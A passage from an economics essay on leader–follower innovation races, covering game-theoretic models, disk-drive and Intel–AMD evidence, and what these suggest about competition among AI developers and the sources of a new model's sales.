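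The fourth condition fails when the cost of an improvement depends on the target and not on the starting point. If a radically new design makes earlier expertise useless, a follower can reach it as cheaply as the leader and improves more in the process. The condition also fails when the leader has used up the easy improvements. Athey and Schmutzler give the example of learning by doing, in which a firm's costs fall as it produces more. The leader produces more and so learns more, until the learning curve flattens and the follower starts to catch up.

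Loyal customers can also reverse the pattern. Alan Beggs and Paul Klemperer studied firms whose customers find it costly to switch. A firm with many such customers has more secure sales today, but it would lose a lot of revenue by cutting its price. It therefore leaves new customers to its smaller rival, and their market shares move closer together.

Strong increasing dominance means that the leader's market share grows, and investing more than its rivals doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the leader has 60 customers and the follower has 40. If both improve equally and each gains 10 customers who are new to the market, the leader's share falls from 60% to about 58%. Athey and Schmutzler concluded that a leader which invests more is more likely to gain share if investment mostly takes customers from rivals than if it mostly brings in new ones. So in a fast-growing AI market, a falling share wouldn't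 show that the leader's technical lead was shrinking.

### Followers that take more risk

These firms all choose how much to invest, but they can also choose what to invest in. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gave two firms the same fixed research budget and two research paths, one slightly more promising than the other. The firms succeed or fail together if they take the same path, and independently if they take different ones. Joint profit is constant, so none of the effects above can operate.

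A leader that is far ahead has little to gain from a longer lead and a lot to lose if the follower catches up, so it wants to take the same path as the follower. If both succeed or both fail, the gap stays the same. The follower wants to take a different path for the same reason. If the paths are equally promising, each firm picks at random. If one is a little better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the follower less than half, because the follower accepts a slightly worse path to be different.

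For example, suppose the better path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. If the leader takes the better path and the follower takes the other, the gap widens 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6), when only the leader succeeds, and narrows 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), when only the follower does. So the follower loses ground on average, even though taking a different path is its best chance of catching up.

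Cabral described the limits of this result. If one path is much better, both firms take it. The argument assumes there are only two firms. He compared it to sailing, where a leading boat can protect its lead over one rival by copying its moves but can't copy a whole fleet. The argument also assumes that both firms choose at the same time. He guessed that if the leader saw the follower's choice first, it would pull away faster, and that if the follower saw the leader's choice first, it would do better than in his model.

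Related models support the claim about risk. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gave conditions under which the leader picks a safe technology and the follower a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models two stages of innovation and finds that the leader also invests more, while the follower is more likely to take the riskier path. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson let firms choose only how variable their progress is, and found that patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind.

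When a follower gambles, it is harder to judge the race from recent releases. The follower may fall further behind over several releases even though its strategy will occasionally put it ahead.

### Which case an AI market would fall into

For AI, I would start with how much a firm earns when its model is second best. If customers see the models as interchangeable apart from quality, and the leader has the computing capacity to serve them all, a follower earns almost nothing. In Vickers's economic model, the leader then keeps winning. If the AI models suit different tasks, or customers use several at once, a follower can still earn a decent profit, and overtaking becomes more likely.

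A shortage of computing capacity would have a similar effect. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that firms that first fix how much they can supply and then compete on price reach the outcome in Cournot's model. An AI leader that has filled its data centers has to leave some customers to its rivals, however good its model is. The effect would last only as long as the shortage, and a large surplus of computing power would move the market back towards Bertrand's case.

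If being second is still profitable, whether the same firm keeps winning depends partly on how far a follower can advance in a single release. Published methods, hired researchers and copying help a follower reach the frontier without repeating every step the leader took, which makes the race more like Vickers's auctions. Better chips, if every firm can buy them, resemble the technology in the model by Iskhakov and colleagues. But if each model depends on the firm's own earlier models, data and tools, each firm advances from where it already stands, and Athey and Schmutzler's conditions favor the leader. They favor it most if a firm's best model does much of the research on the next one, because improvement may then cost the leader less than it costs the follower.

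The size of the improvements matters too. When firms with costs of $45 and $50 compete on quantity, the follower is keener to win a technology that lowers cost to $40, but the leader is slightly keener to win one that lowers it to $34. So an AI race is more likely to stay close with frequent, modest releases than with rare, large ones, provided that a follower can jump to the front with each release. A single unusually large advance could end years of close competition, even if nothing else about the market changed.

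## When followers give up, and how often the race is level

In Vickers's series of auctions, a follower can win the next technology however far behind it is, if it bids enough. In most research races, a follower has to catch up first, and if it is too far behind, trying may be a waste of money. In the 1980s economists worked out when a follower would stop trying. They later built models in which followers keep trying, and used them to study how much of the time the firms would be level.

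### How a small head start can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a race that even a tiny head start decides. Two firms want the same patent, and one starts research a day before the other. Each pays the same fixed amount per month for research, and its chance of making the discovery in a given month rises with the total time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough for one firm to pursue at a profit, but not for two.

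The follower drops out immediately. In the early months, a firm's small chance of success is worth less than its research costs, so research pays off only later. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to keep going even if its rival never quits. From then on, the follower would lose money by continuing, so it would quit. The follower can foresee this, so it has no reason to pay for the earlier months of research.

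This result is odd because the follower is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery. But it cannot become the favorite, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that a follower needs some hope of doing so to stay in the race. They called this kind of overtaking leapfrogging and described two ways it could happen.

The first is research in stages, where firms need a preliminary invention before they can work on the patentable design. The follower may get lucky and make that invention first, and then the leader may be the one to drop out. Depending on the costs and the odds, the follower quits at the start, quits after a certain time without success, or stays in.

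The second is a delay in seeing what the rival is doing. Suppose each firm learns of the other's progress one period late. In each period it can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. A follower one step behind can take two steps and draw level before the leader notices, but a follower two or more steps behind can't, so it drops out.

For example, suppose the patent is worth $100 million, and taking one step in a period costs $8 million while taking two costs $20 million. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would take one step. But if the leader were sure to take one step, the follower would pay $20 million to take two and get an even chance of winning $100 million. So in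 equilibrium both firms randomize. The leader takes two steps 60% of the time and one step otherwise, while the follower takes two steps 24% of the time and otherwise quits. The follower wins about one race in twenty, and on average it gains nothing by trying.

The sooner firms can observe each other, the smaller the lead needed to drive the follower out, and with instant observation any lead is enough. This suggests that secrecy about unreleased AI models helps keep followers in the race. A bigger prize makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but it doesn't bring back a follower that is two steps behind.

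### What counts as far behind

Distance is only one of the things a follower has to consider. In work that appeared in 1985, Vickers and Christopher Harris studied a race in which two firms take turns to move towards a finishing line, each seeing exactly what the other has done. They found that one firm usually wins as if it had no rival, because the other gives up. Which firm that is depends on four things:

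- how much each firm values the prize;
- how patient each firm is;
- how much progress each firm gets for its money;
- how far each firm is from the finish.

Suppose a firm's progress in one move is the square root of what it spends, in millions of dollars. The prize is worth $9 million to firm A and $4 million to firm B, and both are 2.5 units from the finish. Either could finish in one move for $6.25 million, but only A would make a profit. B could make a smaller, cheaper move, but A would then finish on its next turn. So B spends nothing, and A can take its time.

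B gives up here even though it is level with A, and it might give up even if it were ahead. Under this square-root rule, if the moves are small and frequent and the firms differ only in how much they value the prize, a firm that values it four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival quit.

Vickers thought these factors would mostly favor an established firm. It may already have a sales network, which makes a new product worth more to it, and it may have more research experience and cheaper access to finance. In AI, these factors could instead favor a follower. A follower owned by a large, rich company might be more patient than a leader that depends on outside investors, and it could stay in a race that a smaller firm equally far behind would leave.

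Harris and Vickers also analyzed a race in which one firm cares only about stopping the other from winning, as a monopolist might when a newcomer threatens to enter its market. This firm has a further advantage because it doesn't have to reach the finish, only to be able to respond if the challenger moves. The challenger may give up even if the defender is further from the finish, is less efficient at research and has less at stake. When the challenger gives up, neither firm does any research.

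All this assumes that research involves no luck and that each firm knows everything about the other. Vickers called this the least satisfactory aspect of the models. A follower that might get lucky has a reason to keep going.

### A tug-of-war

Vickers added luck in a model he compared to a tug-of-war. Two firms work through a series of research stages, and the first to get a certain number of stages ahead wins a prize. A firm that works harder is more likely to complete its next stage soon, but its costs rise with the square of its effort. The firms don't discount the future, so they don't mind waiting.

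Each firm's effort turns out to be proportional to what it would gain by moving up one stage. If n is the number of stages a firm is ahead, and is negative for a firm that is behind, then:

effort = effort when level × 2^(−n(n − 1)/2)

The table shows a race that a firm wins by getting three stages ahead, with the effort of a level firm set at 100.

| Gap | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage first | Chance that the leader wins |
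|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| One stage | 100 | 50 | 67% | 81% |
| Two stages | 50 | 12.5 | 80% | 96% |

When one firm is two stages ahead, the firms' combined effort is less than a third of what it was when they were level. The follower has little to gain from completing the next stage, since it would still be behind and would probably still lose. The leader can reduce its effort because the follower has reduced its own. But the follower doesn't quit entirely, because in this model a very small effort costs almost nothing.

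Vickers thought few real competitions were like a tug-of-war, so he also modeled a race won by the first firm to complete a fixed number of stages. The firms again try hardest when they are close together, and being close to a rival can raise effort more than being close to the end. A leader with two stages left works nearly twice as hard as a leader with one stage left, when the rival has three left in both cases. Harris and Vickers returned to races with uncertainty in a 1987 article.

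### Followers that keep going

In some later models, followers have a reason to keep trying. In Andrews (2016), *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower can overtake the leader with one success from any distance. The conventional research method costs the follower more the further behind it is, because it has more to learn. An unconventional method is less likely to work but costs the same at any distance. Once the gap is large enough, the follower switches to the unconventional method, and its effort stops falling as the gap grows. Making this method cheaper also reduces both firms' efforts when they are close, because falling far behind becomes less harmful and getting far ahead becomes less valuable.

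Andrews gives the example of two IBM researchers in Zurich who discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s. Most of the field expected the next advance to come from organic compounds. Neither researcher was an expert in these, and they tried something else. A far-behind follower may gamble in Cabral's models too, but it does so to be different from the leader, whereas Andrews's follower gambles because the usual method is no longer viable for it. Andrews also cites work by Hörner showing that if firms can advance only one step at a time, effort need not be highest when they are close.

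*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers and describes one outcome in which the follower never gives up. Each firm's profit rises smoothly with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and development has no direct cost, so being behind is no reason to stop. The leader sometimes pauses because capabilities that run too far ahead of safety research expose both firms to a disaster, and the follower catches up during the pause.

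Whether an AI follower would give up therefore depends largely on what second place is worth and what it costs to stay in the race. The 1980s results apply best to races for a single prize that only one firm can win. A follower that can still sell the second-best model and try again with the next release seems more likely to cut back than to quit.

### The step-by-step model

Economists have studied how often followers catch up, if they keep trying, with step-by-step models, in which a follower has to draw level before it can take the lead. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) allows gaps of any size between leader and follower. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a simpler version that can be solved exactly. In these papers, a "neck-and-neck" industry is one whose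 two firms have equally good technology.

The simpler version works as follows:

- Two firms are either level or one step apart.
- A leader earns a profit of π₁ per period and a follower earns nothing.
- Each of two level firms earns (1 − Δ)π₁. So Δ is the difference between a leader's profit and a level firm's, as a share of the leader's profit, and it is larger when level firms compete harder. If Δ is 1, a price war leaves them with nothing. If Δ is 0.5, they avoid competing and split a leader's profit between them.
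- A level firm chooses a research effort n₀ and a follower chooses n₋₁. Effort is the rate at which a firm succeeds, so an effort of 0.5 means one success every two periods on average. An effort of n costs n²/2 per period.
- A follower also catches up by imitation at a rate h, which costs it nothing.
- A leader does no research. If it took another step, the follower would automatically learn its previous technology and still be only one step behind.

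To find the firms' efforts, let V₁, V₀ and V₋₁ be the values of leading, being level and following. If the firms don't discount the future, each earns the same long-run average profit per period, ρ, whatever position it starts from. In every position, ρ equals the firm's current profit, minus its research costs, plus or minus what it can expect to gain or lose by changing position:

Leader: ρ = π₁ − (n₋₁ + h)(V₁ − V₀)

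Level firm: ρ = (1 − Δ)π₁ − n₀²/2 + n₀(V₁ − V₀) − n₀(V₀ − V₋₁)

Follower: ρ = −n₋₁²/2 + (n₋₁ + h)(V₀ − V₋₁)

The last term for the level firm is the risk that its rival succeeds first. Each firm raises its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which means that n₀ = V₁ − V₀ and n₋₁ = V₀ − V₋₁. Putting these into the three equations and subtracting one from another removes ρ and leaves:

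n₀²/2 + hn₀ = Δπ₁

n₋₁²/2 + (h + n₀)n₋₁ = (1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀²/2

These are ordinary quadratic equations, and their positive solutions are:

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2Δπ₁)

n₋₁ = −(h + n₀) + √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁)

A level race ends when either firm succeeds, which happens at a rate of 2n₀. A follower draws level at a rate of n₋₁ + h. Over a long period the race must enter and leave the level state equally often, so:

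share of time level = (n₋₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₋₁ + h)

The table uses a leader's profit of π₁ = 0.5.

| Δ (share of a leader's profit that a level firm lacks) | h (imitation rate) | n₀ (effort of a level firm) | n₋₁ (effort of a follower) | Share of time level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 53% |
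| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 35% |

The first row goes beyond the original model, in which Δ is at least 0.5 because two level firms together earn no more than one leader. With Δ at 0.1, two level firms together earn 1.8 times as much as a leader. This could happen if their AI models suited different customers, so that being level reduced their profits only slightly.

### Why a bigger reward for leading makes level races rarer

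Raising Δ makes it more rewarding to pull ahead of a level rival, so level firms do more research and one of them soon takes the lead. It also makes catching up less rewarding, because a follower that draws level enters a market where neither firm earns much. The follower still does some research, but mainly for the chance to take the lead later. With h at 0.1, raising Δ from 0.5 to 1 shortens the average time that firms stay level from 0.8 periods to about 0.55, and lengthens the average time before a follower catches up from 1.8 periods to 2.2.

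This goes against the forum argument that the disk drive race should be close if a better product takes many customers from rivals. In the step-by-step model, a large reward for pulling ahead makes the race less close. The forum argument assumes that a trailing firm's next product can put it in front, as in Vickers's auctions. If the firm can only draw level, the result is mostly lower prices for the customers it hoped to win.

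Faster imitation has the opposite effect. With Δ at 0.5, raising h from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the share of time the race is level from 31% to 53%. Level firms do less research because any lead will be shorter, and followers do less partly because they can wait to copy. But the follower's total rate of catching up, n₋₁ + h, still rises from 0.56 to 0.81. Even when level firms earn nothing, the faster imitation keeps the race level 35% of the time, slightly more than the 31% with Δ at 0.5 and slow imitation. So imitation may matter as much as the payoffs do, and an estimate of how close an AI race will be needs a figure for how quickly followers copy the leader.

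The overall size of the market matters much less. If π₁ quadruples while Δ stays at 0.5 and h at 0.1, the share of time the race is level falls only from 31% to 29%, because level firms and followers both work about twice as hard.

### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues used the same model to predict an inverted U, in which more competition first speeds up innovation and then slows it down. In the model, competition makes level firms innovate more and followers innovate less. The effect on level firms matters more when competition is weak, because the race is then level more of the time. Once competition is strong, one firm is usually ahead, so the effect on followers matters more.

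In the formulas, innovation peaks exactly where the race is level a third of the time. With π₁ at 0.5 and h at 0.3, the peak is at a Δ of about 0.73. But the curve is nearly flat, and innovation at the peak is only about 2% faster than when Δ is 0.5 or 1. As Δ rises from 0.5 to 1, innovation slows throughout if h is 0.1 and speeds up throughout if h is 0.5.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found a clear inverted U relationship between competition and innovation in data on 311 British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation was highest near the middle of the range, where margins were about 5%. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they repeated the analysis using changes in competition that came from government policy,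 such as privatizations and the European single market, and found much the same result.

They also tested whether stronger competition goes with a larger technology gap, the prediction that matters more for an AI race. They measured the gap by how far the average firm's productivity fell short of the best firm's in its industry. The gap was larger when competition was stronger, even after they allowed for permanent differences between industries. This was surprising, since one might expect strong competition to drive out the weakest firms and so narrow the gap. However, the effect was small. A typical difference in competition went with a gap about 2 percentage points wider, compared with an average gap of 49%. The average firm's distance from the best in an industry as broad as motor vehicles is also a poor guide to the distance between the top two, so the result is only weak support for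 applying the model to AI.

### Larger gaps, more firms and fixed costs

A model in which firms can never be more than one step apart can't show a leader pulling steadily away. Aghion, Harris and colleagues removed that limit, added discounting, and let the two firms' products differ to varying degrees. Using numbers chosen to resemble the American economy after the Second World War, they still found that level races became steadily rarer as competition increased and more common as imitation became easier. The first small increases in imitation had the largest effect.

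But in their model, a follower can still catch up completely with one success, however far behind it is. When they made catching up harder for followers that were further behind, level races became rarer. Leaders and level firms did more research, because a longer lead was now safer, and followers did less. So the table's percentages probably overstate how often an AI race would be level if each AI model builds on the one before and followers can't skip steps.

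Both versions also have exactly two firms and no new entrants. With several followers, there are more chances that one will catch up, but each has less to gain if it may have to share the top position. The formulas don't show which effect would be larger.

The model's last limit is that it assumes staying in the race costs nothing apart from research effort, which a firm can make as small as it likes. An AI developer may have to keep paying for a minimum amount of computing and staff to have any chance of catching up. With Δ at 0.5 and h at 0.1, each firm's long-run average profit after research costs is about 0.15 per period, or 31% of what a leader earns before those costs. If Δ is 1, the share falls to 19%. If the fixed cost of staying in were higher than this average profit, both firms would lose money for as long as both remained, as in the first race that Fudenberg and colleagues described,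 and the follower would probably be the one to leave. Fiercer competition between level firms therefore makes level races rarer and lowers the fixed cost at which a follower would drop out for good.

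## What the records of disk drives and processors show

The theories differ on whether followers catch up, so this section looks at two industries that have already been through many rounds of innovation. The comparison with AI began with disk drives, and the trade publication *DISK/TREND Reports* covered the world's manufacturers for more than two decades. The market for PC processors, by contrast, had only two serious competitors, and one of them kept most of the customers throughout.

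### Which disk-drive makers moved ahead

Lerner found that disk-drive firms behind the leader innovated more, and added controls for technological opportunity, shortage of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own computers, and where there were many entrants. In both cases, a firm probably has less reason to react to any one rival.

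In *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, Franco and Filson (2000) report from Lerner's work that in the 1970s and 1980s, followers close to the leaders tended to catch up, while those further back were more likely to leave the industry. This roughly matches the guess in the reply to Tanae's forum question and the predictions of theories about followers giving up.

Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues (2004), in *Differentiation, Variation and Selection*, studied data density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, in drives made worldwide from 1965 to 1998. They too found leapfrogging, with the leader in one year less likely to innovate in the next than the firms right behind it. This confirms Lerner's result, but it covers the same industry over many of the same years, so it doesn't show that other industries behave the same way.

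They also found that firms far behind didn't disappear as quickly as one would expect in a winner-take-all race. The usual strategic explanations, in which firms survive by choosing different positions in the market, didn't account for this very well. A process in which each firm's density grows by a random percentage did fit the data.

Suppose every firm has an even chance of doubling its density each year. A leader at 8 units then gains an average of 4 units in the next year, while a follower at 2 units gains only 1. But there is a one-in-four chance that only the follower doubles, which would cut the leader's advantage from four times the follower's density to twice. The process favors the leader but doesn't guarantee that it stays ahead. *Selection and variation in organizational evolution* (Carroll, Harrison and McKendrick, 2012) uses simulations to show that differences between firms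 can keep growing under such a process, even when firms with better technology are more likely to survive.

Later figures seem to conflict with Lerner's, but they are weak evidence that leaders improve faster. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared quarterly improvements between 2005 and 2010 and found larger ones at firms that already had higher capacities. In 2.5-inch laptop drives, firms with above-median capacity added an average of 76 gigabytes a quarter to their largest drive, while the others added 40. These are absolute gains, so if the first group's drives held about twice as much to begin with, both groups were improving at about the same percentage rate. The gains also varied so much from quarter to quarter that the 36-gigabyte difference could easily be chance.

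Wu reports that the number of disk drive manufacturers fell from ten at the turn of the century to three in 2011. Industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been behind in technology. So followers close behind the leader may repeatedly overtake it even as the industry shrinks to a few firms.

### When chance looks like strategy

Leapfrogging can result from the timing of releases alone, so it doesn't prove that followers try harder. Suppose two AI firms each release a model once a year, six months apart, and each release beats everything before it. The firm that is behind makes every advance, because the leader is always the firm that released most recently and so has longer to wait until its next release. The lead changes hands twice a year, even if neither firm pays any attention to the other.

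Measurement errors can create the same impression. Suppose two models both deserve a score of 70 on some test, but luck adds or subtracts 5 points from each score. Half the time, one model scores 75 and the other 65. On the next test both will score 70 on average, so the "leader" appears to slip and the "follower" to catch up. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Chance can also look like dominance. Suppose two equally capable firms start level, and after each release a coin toss moves one of them a step forward relative to the other. This is a random walk, in which each step adds to the last and nothing pulls the firms back together. Over ten releases, there is a 49% chance that one of the firms is never behind. An observer might well credit that firm with better management or an advantage that grows with each release. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues more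 generally that random variation in a structured system can produce patterns that look systematic.

Random percentage growth explains why the disk-drive firms spread out, but it gives every firm the same odds of improving, so it can't explain why leaders innovated less often than the firms right behind them. Staggered releases could explain this pattern. The best evidence that strategy mattered is Lerner's finding that the pattern weakened where firms had less reason to watch each other, which release schedules alone wouldn't obviously cause. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a computer company making drives for its own machines differs from an independent drive maker in other ways too.

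For AI, a better test than counting changes of leader would be to compare firms the same length of time after their last release. If those that have been overtaken spend more on research or bring their next release forward, they are probably responding to the race.

### Why established manufacturers were slow to change

Density mostly improved within a given size of drive. The industry also moved to smaller disks several times, from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5, and these changes were much harder on established firms. Igami found that only about half of them adopted the next size, and those that did were roughly two years behind new entrants. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for their old drives shrank.

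Clayton Christensen's work made disk drives the standard example of disruptive innovation. His history, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), argues that the leading manufacturers lost their position because they focused on their main customers and neglected new segments of the market. New firms sold smaller drives in those segments, improved them quickly and eventually took the established markets as well. Most of the integrated companies that had founded the industry were driven out.

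In *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II* (1992), Christensen found that newcomers had an advantage in architectural innovation but not in component innovation. A better component, such as a more sensitive head for reading the disk, fits into an existing design. An architectural change alters how the components work together, as when a manufacturer redesigns the whole drive to make it smaller.

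Igami offered an explanation based on profits. He studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998, because both sizes went into desktop PCs and so competed for the same buyers. His data consist of 259 observations, one for each firm in each year. He used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would substitute one size for the other, then used that estimate to calculate how much profit firms would earn with any given set of competitors. Finally, he estimated the costs of adopting the new size that would best explain which firms adopted it and when.

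Igami used the fitted model to simulate the industry's history with firms ignoring one motive at a time. In the published 2017 study, Igami concluded that the replacement effect explains at least 57% of the gap in innovation between established firms and entrants, up from 51% in the 2013 draft. Established firms were slower even though they had a motive to preempt rivals and adopting the new drive size cost them substantially less than it cost entrants.

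This challenges part of Christensen's account, because a firm that looks sluggish may be sensibly protecting its profits. Igami assumed that every firm correctly foresaw demand, which rules out the possibility that established firms underrated the smaller drives. If they had, however, their reluctance would probably have appeared in the model as a high cost of adoption, and Igami's estimate of that cost was low. A bigger problem is that the model treats all drives of the same size as identical, gives potential entrants only one chance to enter, and picks one outcome where several are possible.

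The 57% is also easy to misapply to an AI race, because Igami compared firms that already sold the old drives with firms that sold nothing. The first group included manufacturers well behind the leader. By the same definition, two AI developers with paying customers are both established firms. The replacement effect would slow each of them in proportion to the profits its new model would displace, so the difference between them could be much smaller than that between either one and a start-up.

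The industry widely shared its plans for smaller drives, and Igami counted bringing one to market as innovation. His result is therefore about when a firm chooses to sell something that everyone knows is coming, and is weaker evidence about who will make a discovery.

### A leader that kept its customers

*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) uses quarterly data from 1993 to 2004 on the prices, production costs, sales, research spending and speed of PC processors. Intel and AMD sold 95% of the processors in PCs during that period, and performance doubled about every seven quarters. AMD spent only about one-fourth as much on research as Intel, yet its best chip improved slightly faster, by an average of 11% a quarter against Intel's 10.2%.

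AMD was the follower for most of this time but had the faster chip in about one of every six quarters. Even in those quarters, its market share never rose above 22%. To explain this, Goettler and Gordon estimated that buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast one from AMD, at a time when Intel's average price was about $220. Some of that preference may reflect Intel's dealings with PC manufacturers. In 2009 Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion to settle claims that it had, among other things, rewarded manufacturers for using only Intel chips.

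So the technical lead changed hands, but the same company kept the commercial lead. An AI follower that overtakes the leader on performance may likewise earn much less than the leader's market share would suggest.

#### What would have happened without AMD

Goettler and Gordon built a model in which firms choose prices and research spending, and buyers decide whether to upgrade now or wait. They fitted it to the data and then removed AMD from the model. The quarterly chance that the best available chip would improve by a 20% step rose from 59.9% to 62.4%. Innovation was therefore 4.2% faster without AMD, but prices were about 50% higher and consumers were $12 billion a year worse off.

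Goettler and Gordon found that Intel would have innovated more without AMD, because processors don't wear out. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases were replacements, so Intel had to compete with the chips it had already sold. Someone with a working computer buys a new one only if it is much faster. A monopolist under this pressure has to keep improving its product, and it can charge more for each improvement than a firm with a rival can. Goettler and Gordon also found that if first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, Intel would have innovated less without AMD than with it.

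The 4.2% depends entirely on the model, because the data include no market without AMD. A formal statistical test rejected the model, as usually happens with models this simple. The model also puts AMD ahead in only about 7% of quarters, when AMD actually led in 17%. I wouldn't put much weight on such a small difference, but the explanation for it seems sound.

#### What kept AMD close

The two firms licensed much of their technology to each other. The model represents this and other spillovers by making a given amount of research more productive for a firm that is behind. In simulations with two identical firms, spillovers of the estimated strength kept them level or one step apart most of the time. Without spillovers, the firms competed hard for the lead at first, and then a follower that fell seven steps behind gave up, when the leader's chip was about 3.6 times as fast as its own.

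Spillovers also made the lead less valuable, because a firm that lost it could expect to regain it. Being ahead rather than behind was worth about $75 billion with spillovers and more than $300 billion without them, although the difference in current profits was similar in both cases.

These simulations support the earlier conclusion that the imitation rate matters as much as the payoffs, but they aren't independent evidence for it. Goettler and Gordon chose the strength of the spillovers partly to reproduce the small gap between Intel and AMD, so spillovers were bound to account for some of the closeness in the model. In their estimates, AMD's research was also nearly twice as productive as Intel's for reasons unrelated to AMD being behind, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

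### How closely AI resembles these industries

The question in *Is AI like disk drives?* has a different answer for each feature of the market.

Lerner and Carroll could say who was ahead because storage density is a single number. This was a simplification even for disk drives, since Wu describes separate markets for desktops, laptops, large computer systems and consumer electronics, with different requirements for speed, reliability and shock resistance. AI models vary more. One may be best at programming, another at writing, and a third nearly as good at both for a fraction of the price. That variety helps followers stay in the race. It also means that a ranking based on one test could show a change of leader that few customers would notice.

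Switching costs probably depend on the customer. Disk-drive makers sold to hundreds of computer manufacturers that rarely signed multi-year contracts and cared mainly about capacity and price. A software company that pays for an AI model by the token is in a similar position, since it can switch suppliers after some testing. People who use a chatbot every day may behave more like Intel's customers and stay with a familiar name. *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress* (Fang and Denrell, 2021) points out that high switching costs can discourage rivals from challenging a leader, because they don't believe they can overtake it. A follower in AI therefore has more reason to compete for software companies than for the general public.

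A new AI model usually goes to the same people who used the old one, as with 3.5-inch drives in desktop PCs, so the replacement effect should operate. For the same reason, most new models resemble Christensen's component innovations, where newcomers had no special advantage. His account would apply better to a new kind of AI system that at first appealed only to customers the leading developers were ignoring.

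AI differs most from processors in durability. A customer who pays by the token owns nothing afterwards, and the developer can withdraw an old model whenever it likes. The leader therefore faces less competition from its own old products, and many AI customers are still buying for the first time. Both facts weaken the reason Intel would have innovated faster alone, so the 4.2% estimate shouldn't be applied to AI. Models that customers can download and keep are a partial exception.

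Goettler and Gordon also tried a version of their model with products that don't last, which makes it closer to AI. As the two firms' products became better substitutes, the firms did more research when level and less when behind, and they were level less often. In the version with durable products, followers did more research too. Aghion and colleagues' step-by-step model gave the same results as the version with products that don't last. This agreement gives the step-by-step model some further support as a guide to AI, although both results are theoretical.

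AI's fixed costs look more like those of processors than those of disk drives. Igami's data include 178 drive manufacturers over 23 years, whereas entry into PC processors was rare. Cyrix, Transmeta and VIA all tried to break into that market and failed. The cost of computing keeps most newcomers away from the AI frontier, and a follower that falls far behind is more likely to leave, or settle for cheaper and less capable models, than to keep competing as many disk-drive makers did.

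Staff move easily between firms in both AI and disk drives. Christensen counted about 40 drive companies founded by people who had left existing ones, around a quarter of all entrants over 20 years. Seven descended from one firm, Shugart, and by 1991 they included the four largest American suppliers of drives to computer manufacturers. Franco and Filson found that firms with better technology produced more of these spin-outs, but larger firms did not. In their model, researchers accept lower pay at an advanced firm because they can learn its methods and later use them at their own companies.

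Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI in much the same way. But departing researchers can take only their knowledge, and in AI they also need money for computing. Researchers changing employers may therefore keep the existing AI developers close together without producing as many new competitors as the disk drive industry had.

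## Estimating the payoffs to a better AI model from market data

Filling in a payoff table for AI requires estimates of how much each release added to its developer's sales and how long the gain lasted. Suppose a new model brings in $100 million a month, of which $50 million comes from users of the firm's older model, $30 million from rivals' customers and $20 million from new uses of AI. The firm's sales have risen by only $50 million a month, and $30 million of that is business stealing. If the firm keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar after paying for computing, and the gain lasts six months, the release is worth $180 million more than releasing nothing.

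Comparing the payoff to a better AI model with being overtaken also requires an estimate of what the firm would have lost to a rival's release. Sales records don't contain that figure, so it has to come from a model of how customers choose.

### Where a new model's sales come from

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers buy access to hundreds of large language models (LLMs) and can easily switch between them. Use of each new model jumped and then leveled off within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious effect on DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew quickly without any obvious fall in the use of comparable models. Fradkin concluded that the Google releases had expanded the market, though Gemini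 2.5 Pro was free at first, with limits on its use.

However, a new model can take business from rivals even if their existing sales don't fall. Daily use of OpenRouter rose about fivefold in the three months Fradkin studied, so a firm whose sales held steady was missing out on new customers. Some of them might have chosen that firm if the new model hadn't appeared, in which case part of the apparent market expansion may have been business stealing.

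Fradkin also found a lot of multihoming, meaning that apps used more than one model. In two popular coding apps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. Fradkin argued that if different models suit different uses, a developer without the best model can still sell its own at a profit.

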